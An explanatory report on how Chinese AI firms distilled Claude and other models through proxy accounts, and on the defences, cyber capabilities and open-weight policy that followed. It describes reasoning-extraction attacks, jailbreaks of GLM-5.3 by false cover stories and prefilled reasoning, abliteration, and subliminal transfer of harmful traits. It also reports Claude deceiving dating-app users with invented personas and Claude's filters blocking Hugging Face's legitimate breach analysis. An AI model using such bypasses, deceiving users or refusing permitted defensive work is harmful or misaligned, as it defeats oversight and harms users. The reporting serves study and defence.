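A company that can't open its own accounts usually goes to a proxy service. These resellers register accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, or use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. They spread requests over many accounts and several cloud platforms, so banning any one account has little effect. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool.

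Proxy services also have customers with no interest in distillation. One was a Chinese studio behind a network of more than 20 dating apps that advertised real people. In two weeks in April, Claude played over 4,700 invented personas in chats with at least 25,000 users.

Once it has access, the copier sends prompts in bulk. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send that once, but a copier sends tens of thousands of variations through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

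The copier can train on the answers directly, as Stanford did with Alpaca, or use Claude to invent tasks for reinforcement learning. It can also use Claude as a grader. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against marking criteria, and those scores could then serve as rewards for tasks that the simple checking programs behind R1 couldn't mark. Zhipu used Claude to grade outputs, filter training data and tidy up reasoning it had collected. If Claude only grades, the student model's training data may contain no sentences that Claude wrote, so nobody could find the copying by comparing the two models' texts.

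The copiers mainly wanted Claude's reasoning traces. Claude normally gives users only a summary of its reasoning, so they tried to obtain the full text by disguising their requests or by exploiting how the service carried protected reasoning from one request to the next. One company tested more than 12,000 approaches and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. In July, independent researchers found weaknesses of this kind in services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. They reported the weaknesses privately, and their attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the report.

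A company can also buy other people's conversations with Claude. Some proxy services and other intermediaries save their users' exchanges, often without telling them, and sell the transcripts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and didn't disclose who owned it. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had built it to collect training data. That is plausible, but MiniMax could also have built it to make money from reselling access.

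Resold transcripts are much harder to stop than direct requests because the buyer doesn't need to contact Anthropic's servers, and the original user may have had a valid account.

### Customers' requests sent on to Claude

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek picked out customers using its models through programming tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and forwarded some of their requests.

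Xiaomi's customers got their answers from the company's own MiMo models. Xiaomi then replayed the saved sessions through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free, and then extended the offer, to attract developers whose sessions it could use. The evidence is that most of the replaying began as the free period was ending. Free trials are common, so the timing is at most weak evidence.

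Like the ShareGPT conversations behind Vicuna, these sessions gave the copiers real users' requests, which a model has difficulty inventing.

The people who made these requests almost certainly didn't know where their data was going. Someone who typed a question into Kimi had chosen to trust Moonshot, but the question also went through a reseller that used fake accounts, and then to Anthropic in the United States. The traffic from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi included names, email addresses and company documents from hundreds of people, who wrote in at least a dozen languages. Many reached the Chinese models through routing services that are popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi's traffic exposed Americans' data. Anthropic thinks the practice probably broke privacy laws and the companies' own terms, but it doesn't know whether Moonshot told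 its customers about it.

Some of the material was highly sensitive. A computer technician working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry exposed working passwords for a government database. Another user, who Anthropic thought was probably connected to the Chinese army, asked Kimi to judge whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites. Anthropic can describe these cases only because the requests reached its servers and its investigators looked at them. This means an American AI company read the data of Chinese and Russian officials who had avoided American AI services.

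Forwarding also complicates comparisons between models. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service that week might have been testing Claude on some of the questions. Testers can avoid this by running downloaded weights on their own computers.

### How strong the attributions are

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. In February it relied on matching IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans.

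This is good evidence if Anthropic has described it correctly, particularly where it leads to individual employees. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the records behind them, so outsiders can't check for mistakes. Mistakes are more likely because the companies shared proxy networks. Some of the accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so each company's count depends on how Anthropic separated the requests. Anthropic also has interests at stake, since it loses business to cheaper Chinese models and used the February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported.

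OpenAI has separately reported an attempt by people connected with Moonshot to copy its models' capabilities. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent it 16,000 requests that used an extraction technique. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI linked these requests to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had shut the activity down by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core part of the cluster to people associated with Moonshot, but it wasn't sure that a single group was behind all of it and didn't say how many attempts succeeded. OpenAI competes with Moonshot too, so its report isn't neutral confirmation, but two companies with separate records reached similar conclusions.

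Responding to an allegation by the Trump administration, Moonshot denied in July that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation and credited its own innovations, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). The denial doesn't address Anthropic's claims about forwarded requests, which Anthropic published later. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's account of its campaign in October.

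The Chinese government has rejected the accusations as American AI "hegemonism" and says that American companies do similar things. It also threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article gives some support to the claim about American companies, citing a *South China Morning Post* report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so Thinking Machines did not need fraudulent accounts to use it.

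Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments.

Distillation probably doesn't amount to theft under current American law. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a trade secrets claim would be very unlikely to succeed against distillation as the companies describe it. It also warns that if every breach of a website's terms counted as theft, the word would have no limits. It sees the false identities as a bigger legal problem for the copiers, since getting around access controls by deception could support a civil or criminal case.

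### What a count of exchanges can show

Even if exact, the counts don't measure how much the copiers' models improved. As a rough comparison, DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason with 800,000 examples from R1's training. Alibaba's count is nearly 190 times that, and on its busiest days it collected almost four times as many exchanges as DeepSeek's whole set. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through the program Zhipu used to clean up extracted reasoning, nearly as many as in DeepSeek's set. By this standard, every company in the September table had more than enough material except Xiaomi, which had half as much as DeepSeek used.

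However, the comparison probably overstates how productive the campaigns were. DeepSeek counted its 800,000 examples after discarding wrong answers, while Anthropic counted raw exchanges. Agentic work also takes many exchanges per task, because the model replies separately after each step. If a typical task took 50 steps, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover about 3 million tasks. Some exchanges added no new examples. Zhipu made more than 3 million requests during those ten days in June, mostly to clean up text it already had.

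The student models also differ. DeepSeek was training small models that could barely do this kind of mathematics, while Alibaba and Moonshot already had strong reasoning models, which presumably had less to learn from each example.

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, made the best-known sceptical case in response to the February disclosure, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He estimated that, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot had collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion, and Lambert thought ten times as much would be reasonable to use. He therefore accepted that the two companies had taken enough to improve their models meaningfully. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, and probably the work of a small team that most of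 the company knew nothing about.

Applying his estimate to Alibaba gives 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Much of that would be repetition, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation with each step.

Lambert's main objection was that having the data is not enough to build a strong model. Benefiting from it takes skill, because researchers have often found that adding a stronger model's answers to the training mix unexpectedly makes the student model worse. The best models also depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which Claude's text cannot replace. He thought Chinese companies were good at this and that distillation was not a crucial factor in their success. He saw distillation mostly as a way to get more computing power, since a company that can't buy enough chips can pay for answers produced on someone else's.

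Lambert's remarks about DeepSeek are out of date, since Anthropic later counted 80 times as many exchanges from the company in two weeks. His argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the counts and still holds.

Anthropic responded to such doubts in September, saying its own research had found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than the copiers had collected, but it gave no figures. The most useful evidence would come from training the same student model with and without Claude's answers, at the scale of these campaigns. Only the accused companies could run that comparison on their own models.

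Distillation very likely gave the Chinese companies a faster start in areas where Claude was unusually good, such as agentic programming, but nobody has shown that it explains most of their progress. An American official went further, telling Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. All three spoke anonymously.

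### What Chinese documents show

Chinese researchers and companies have written openly about training on American models' outputs. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes the results.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained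 a smaller model on those plans. Reuters also found companies that had built software to automate distillation, and specialist workers who prepared the data.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team pays once for an American model to answer a hard question, then can use the answer in training as often as it likes. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

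An earlier Reuters review, published in July, covered more than 80 papers and patents linked to the Chinese military and other security institutions. Military Times reports that one army unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could do the same work inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that classifies social media posts. Both groups wanted a small model for one purpose and didn't need to match the general abilities of Claude or ChatGPT.

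These documents are harder to dismiss than Anthropic's counts because the copiers wrote them. They show that the practice is common and respectable enough to publish. But they mostly describe small projects using OpenAI's models and don't confirm that any company ran millions of requests through fake accounts. Distillation isn't illegal. Chinese government policy, including a manufacturing plan that eight agencies issued in January 2026, encourages it as a cheap way to spread AI through industry, but doesn't call for distilling American models. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

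### Defences at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic at first relied mainly on better detection. It built classifiers, programs trained to recognise suspicious requests, and shared technical clues with other AI developers and cloud companies. It also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had often exploited. By September it was trying to link suspicious accounts to the company behind them so that it could ban the whole network at once. It could also demand proof of identity from users who seemed to be reselling Claude or working from an unsupported country.

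Over the summer and autumn, Anthropic concentrated on protecting reasoning traces. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes the measures. On its newest models, Anthropic stopped new API customers from changing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could expose protected reasoning. It also stopped older models, which have weaker protections, from reading traces written by newer ones. A two-stage classifier blocks requests that seem designed to extract reasoning, and Anthropic sometimes bans the accounts involved within two hours of a campaign's start.

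On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that early evidence suggested distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. The figure covers only reasoning tokens on Anthropic's own platform. It excludes ordinary answers, which copiers can also train on, and transcripts they buy from resellers. A copier who switched from Claude to another provider would count as a success for the defenses. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the new system.

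OpenAI published its own results on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It had six models attack its systems automatically and adapt their methods to the responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Asianet Newsable reports in *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* that the success rate for recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

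The two companies' percentages are not comparable, because Anthropic estimated how much real copiers were getting and OpenAI estimated how often simulated attacks worked. A low success rate also matters less to an attacker who can make many attempts. At 0.2%, a million similar attempts would yield about 2,000 traces, twice as many as the s1 project needed, unless OpenAI noticed and closed the accounts first. OpenAI has been closing accounts on a large scale, taking action against thousands to tens of thousands each week.

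OpenAI also tested how much hidden reasoning helps a copier. It trained two versions of the same student model on another model's work in programming and defensive security. It gave one version the exact reasoning and the other what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After fine-tuning, the version trained on exact reasoning usually did better on security tests. OKDiario reports that after further reinforcement learning, that version stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested and did worse than the other with less. OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning can limit what a copier gains. The result also suggests that a copier with good reinforcement learning can get much of the benefit from text that any customer can see.

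### What the defences cost

Copiers or their resellers pay for Claude's answers, so Anthropic loses revenue when it blocks them. In its stock market prospectus, the company estimated that customers it later found to be breaking its rules had provided 5 to 7% of its revenue. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) applied this share to revenue of $33.2 billion for January to September 2026 and got $1.66 to $2.33 billion. That total includes everyone who broke the rules, such as people in China who only wanted to use Claude. The share that came from distillers is unknown.

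Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A company that gives up that much revenue probably sees copying as a serious threat, though it may also have other reasons to publicise it.

The safeguards also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That is low, but if it applies to each request, a service handling 100 million legitimate requests could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated probing expensive, so customers can be charged for requests that were blocked by mistake.

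Developers have had to change their software too. Many programs edit earlier parts of a conversation for innocent reasons, such as shortening it, and the new rules treat this as a possible attack. Anthropic offers a setting that discards the affected reasoning instead, but warns that this can make Claude produce many more tokens, which customers pay for. It recommends the setting only until developers have updated their programs.

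Researchers lose some access as well. Lambert thinks Google soon began hiding reasoning traces like those the s1 project had used, probably because it feared distillation. A university group that generates training data also sends large numbers of similar prompts, which is one of the patterns Anthropic looks for. Such work is common. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop Olmo 3 and that OpenAI itself sells distillation tools to business customers.

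In 2022 and 2023, small developers worried about the ban on training competing models, but according to Lambert, AI companies never acted against them and the worry faded during 2024. Automatic filters could revive the worry because they act on patterns of use and can't easily distinguish a student's project from a competitor's. Researchers can avoid the problem by distilling an open-weight model whose licence allows it, and many of the leading ones are Chinese.

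## GLM-5.3: which abilities and safeguards pass to a copy

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu, one of the companies Anthropic had caught distilling Claude, announced its GLM-5.3 model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing. Anthropic had linked over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Zhipu in June and July, so GLM-5.3 may have learned some of its skill from a closed model, but its safeguards were much weaker than Claude's.

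In September the FBI and two other US security agencies said that Zhipu and three other Chinese companies had extracted abilities from American models. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Zhipu had already offered its own explanation in its launch post, quoted by KrASIA, which described "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities". This suggests that the hacking skill grew out of training in programming.

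### How well GLM-5.3 can hack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner hasn't allowed. Many models can spot vulnerabilities, but far fewer can turn one into a working exploit without help.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

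Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also tested the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they compare it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations that April. On a test using flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2, released two months before GLM-5.3, did so in none.

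These success rates are low, but an attacker can try many times and needs only one working exploit. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a trial in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and combined them into an exploit. This took eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. In another session, the full model helped researchers find new flaws in a browser and build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

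Anthropic sells a competing product and wants tighter controls on Chinese AI, but testers with less at stake also found a large improvement. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, so GLM-5.3 seems closer to the leaders at writing single exploits than at running a whole attack.

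GLM-5.2 had shown the same pattern. On short cyber tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was about seven months older. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, considers the second result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios.

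By these measures, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of a little over four months, which they used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. However, some owners of affected systems will not have installed the fixes before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

### Whether the skill came from Claude

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, sent its millions of requests to Claude in June and July, and in August announced a model that was much better at hacking. This timing suggests that Claude's answers may have contributed to the improvement. But many of the requests asked Claude to tidy up reasoning Zhipu already had, and the dates alone can't separate the effect of Claude's answers from that of Zhipu's own training.

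Comparing the accused companies also shows that the volume of copying doesn't determine how well a model can hack. Anthropic attributed nearly seven times as many exchanges to Moonshot as to Zhipu, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored zero on the internal test where Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 4%. Some of Moonshot's exchanges probably came too late to help train K3, and the companies may have asked for different things.

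A White House memo of 23 April said that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1. The memo's claim is hard to test because nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of any GLM model came from distillation. A company can also add its own reinforcement learning to a distilled model, so the copy can surpass the original.

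The closest thing to a controlled test for cyber skills is OpenAI's November comparison of student models trained with and without the teacher model's exact reasoning. The advantage from training on that reasoning did not reliably last through further reinforcement learning, so a copier with enough skill and computing power might not need the exact reasoning.

### Dangerous skill from harmless answers

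Developers try to keep dangerous knowledge inside a closed model by making it refuse dangerous requests. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, presented in 2026, Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues showed that refusals may not be enough to protect knowledge of chemical weapons. A leading closed model could answer questions in this field well but refuses the dangerous ones, so the researchers started with an open-weight model that would attempt any question but answered badly. They fine-tuned it on the closed model's answers to harmless chemistry questions only, then tested it on dangerous ones.

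They measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

gap recovered = (student's score after training − its score before) / (closed model's score − student's score before)

In an invented example, an open model scores 20 and a closed model scores 80. If the open model reaches 44 after training on the closed model's answers, it has recovered 24 of the 60 points between them, or 40% of the gap. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested four open models with two grading methods, and the open model improved every time. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open model's own answers didn't give the same consistent gains. Training on answers about everyday chemistry with no apparent connection to weapons worked about two-thirds as well as training directly on the dangerous material.

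The likely explanation is that the open model already had much of the relevant knowledge from its original training and learned to use it better, as the students of reasoning models did. Training on answers from unrelated subjects helped somewhat less, so the students had learned more than a general style. Students also improved more when the closed model was better, so this risk grows as closed models improve, even if copiers' methods stay the same.

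A filter that examines one request at a time has nothing to block, because each request really is harmless. The researchers suggest checking who the customers are or removing dangerous knowledge from open models before release.

The researchers graded written answers, and their automatic graders agreed with human experts 75% and 88% of the time, depending on the method. A better written answer doesn't mean that a reader could make anything. The researchers also left open whether the result holds in other fields. If it holds for software, a company could improve a model's hacking by collecting only good answers to ordinary programming questions, and the model's cyber skill would be both "emergent" and a result of distillation. Nobody has shown this for GLM-5.3.

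### Subliminal learning

A student model can even pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

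The researchers repeated this with a teacher they had made harmful by training it to write insecure code. They filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions. Students trained on a normal model's numbers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, or very similar ones. Numbers from the OpenAI model did not pass its tastes on to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's special training changed the shared starting weights by a small amount *d*. On some unrelated prompt, this changes the output by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each part of the output responds to each weight. A student that starts from the original weights and takes one small step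 towards the teacher's output changes its own weights by

step = η Jᵀ J d

where η is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by *d*:

d · step = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step can't take the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt was about.

Suppose a model has just two weights, and training it to prefer owls raises the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. Its answers to number prompts depend on the sum of the two weights, which rises by 0.3. A student that starts from the same weights is then trained on those answers. They don't show how the 0.3 was divided, so gradient descent raises each of the student's weights by 0.15. If the first weight also affects which animal the model names, the student has moved three-quarters of the way towards the teacher's preference for owls. In a model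 that started from different weights, the weights used to continue number lists would have no such link to owls.

Claude and the GLM models come from different companies and presumably don't share a starting point, so the GLM models are unlikely to have inherited Claude's hidden traits this way, good or bad. The finding matters more to developers who distill their own models and to hobbyists who train one version of an open-weight model on another's answers, because they could pass on a fault that inspecting the training text would not reveal.

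### Why the safeguards mostly stay behind

Distillation can copy refusals, because they appear in the answers, but not filters, monitoring or account checks. A copier has little reason to collect refusals, though. It asks about the skills it wants, and a program or another model then picks out the answers worth training on. A refusal to a programming task looks like a failed attempt and is discarded. Harmful questions would produce the most refusals, but asking them could also get the copier's accounts banned.

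Some caution does pass to a copy. Imitations of ChatGPT became less toxic because their training data included its refusals, and Tang and Yen's student models picked up part of a teacher model's attitude to risk from ordinary correct answers. The students were small and the teacher was larger, so a shared starting point probably doesn't explain the transfer. A cautious model may simply write more careful answers, and a student can learn that care from the text. But even the cautious teacher's student often chose the harmful option, so the inherited caution is a weak safeguard.

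In Anthropic's tests, the released GLM-5.3 model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Nobody outside Zhipu can tell whether it learned to refuse from Claude's answers or from Zhipu's own safety training. But the model didn't refuse any tasks in Irregular's simulated attacks, perhaps because a simulation looks more like a legitimate security exercise than a blunt request for malware does.

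The refusals were also easy to get around. A prompt with a false cover story worked 64% of the time. Writing the opening of the model's reasoning, so that it began with agreement and continued from there, worked 92% of the time. A company that serves a closed model can forbid customers to do this, but whoever runs downloaded weights controls all the text the model receives. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. As in the US government's tests of R1, the comparison is uneven, because the closed model also had its developer's filters.

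CAISI (2026) considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its safeguards let it help write exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' did. But it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, which suggests Zhipu had put some work into safety.

### Models with the refusals removed

The usual way to remove a model's refusals is called abliteration. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that refusing depends largely on one pattern in a model's internal activity. A program can find this pattern by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, then alter the weights so that the pattern no longer forms. This takes much less computing than training.

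When Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, its refusal rate fell to 6%. The smaller Flash version's fell to 14%. The altered model could still do most of its normal work. Tom's Hardware points out that running the full GLM-5.3 takes expensive hardware. Most people couldn't run it at home, but a criminal group could rent a server.

Most people don't need to alter a model themselves. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", though many are probably different sizes and file formats of the same few models. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

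Mindgard also showed that prompting alone can bypass a model's safeguards. After it persuaded Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 that it was in a safe testing environment, the model gave instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. The model still refused to plan an actual bombing, but then wrote a jailbreak that produced a second assistant with even fewer limits. The process took a week. Mindgard said it told Moonshot and got no reply. The test doesn't establish whether the instructions would have worked, or how much they added to what a determined person could find elsewhere.

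### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that knows its safeguards will be removed can test the model without them before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with good engineers and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further.

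The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser, expert data and practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on puzzles from hacking competitions.

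Even after this, gpt-oss was less capable overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On outside biology tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

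They had not given the rival open models the same dangerous training, so the real gap was probably even smaller. They also found that halving some of the biology data in the original training had no clear effect. This is discouraging for developers who hope to make open models safe by leaving out dangerous material, although halving the data is only a mild form of that approach.

The method is sound, and more informative than counting how often the released model refuses. But because it compares each release with the open models that already exist, small increases can add up to a large one while each release looks harmless beside the one before. The reassuring result also applies only to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models of 2025 struggled to carry out complex cyber operations from start to finish, and a year later GLM-5.3 completed some of Irregular's simulated operations.

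Zhipu let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 for two weeks, then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work and have set no end date for this restriction.

### Misuse that developers can and cannot see

The best-documented attacks of 2026 used a closed model. Anthropic described operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to test whether security products could detect its malware and to rewrite it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, a French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for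 passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

These attackers used Claude despite its filters and the risk of a ban, when they could have downloaded an open-weight model with neither. They probably found Claude better or more convenient. But the cases end in August, just as GLM-5.3's weights came out, so they can't show what attackers have chosen since.

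Anthropic found these operations because they ran on its servers. Nobody can publish the same kind of account for GLM-5.3 or Kimi, so the known cases mostly come from documents. CNAS cites evidence that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan worked with a company on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. Keeping the weights closed would not have prevented this, because the army could have dealt with DeepSeek directly. As with LLaMA, the small number of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that few have happened.

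### The defenders' case for open weights

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attackers' code, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the work as exploit writing and blocked it. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead, including Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, noted the irony that a Chinese model had helped an American company against another American company's agents while Washington was debating whether to ban open weights.

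The mistake is hard to avoid because analyzing an attack involves much the same steps as building one. The developer of a closed model can give known defenders looser limits, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But a company in the middle of a break-in may not have registered for that access, and may not want to send its stolen data and internal logs to an outside service. The company avoids both problems if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

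More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a broader version of this argument in a letter that month. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Several signatories profit when more people run AI models on rented computers or their own chips. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that open weights were at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

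The Hugging Face case supports the companies' claim that refusals can hurt defenders when they most need help, but it doesn't settle whether defenders gain more than attackers overall. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and wait for everyone to install it. Defenders also have less time to do this than they did through most of 2025, when open models trailed closed ones by six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

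## Kimi K3: what copying does to prices, market lead and policy

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. K3 came close to Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5, on many tests and cost less than a third as much per token of output. Six days after the announcement, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. The dispute made distillation a diplomatic issue and raised the question of how much a cheaper model that performs nearly as well hurts the leading companies.

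### K3 beside the closed leaders

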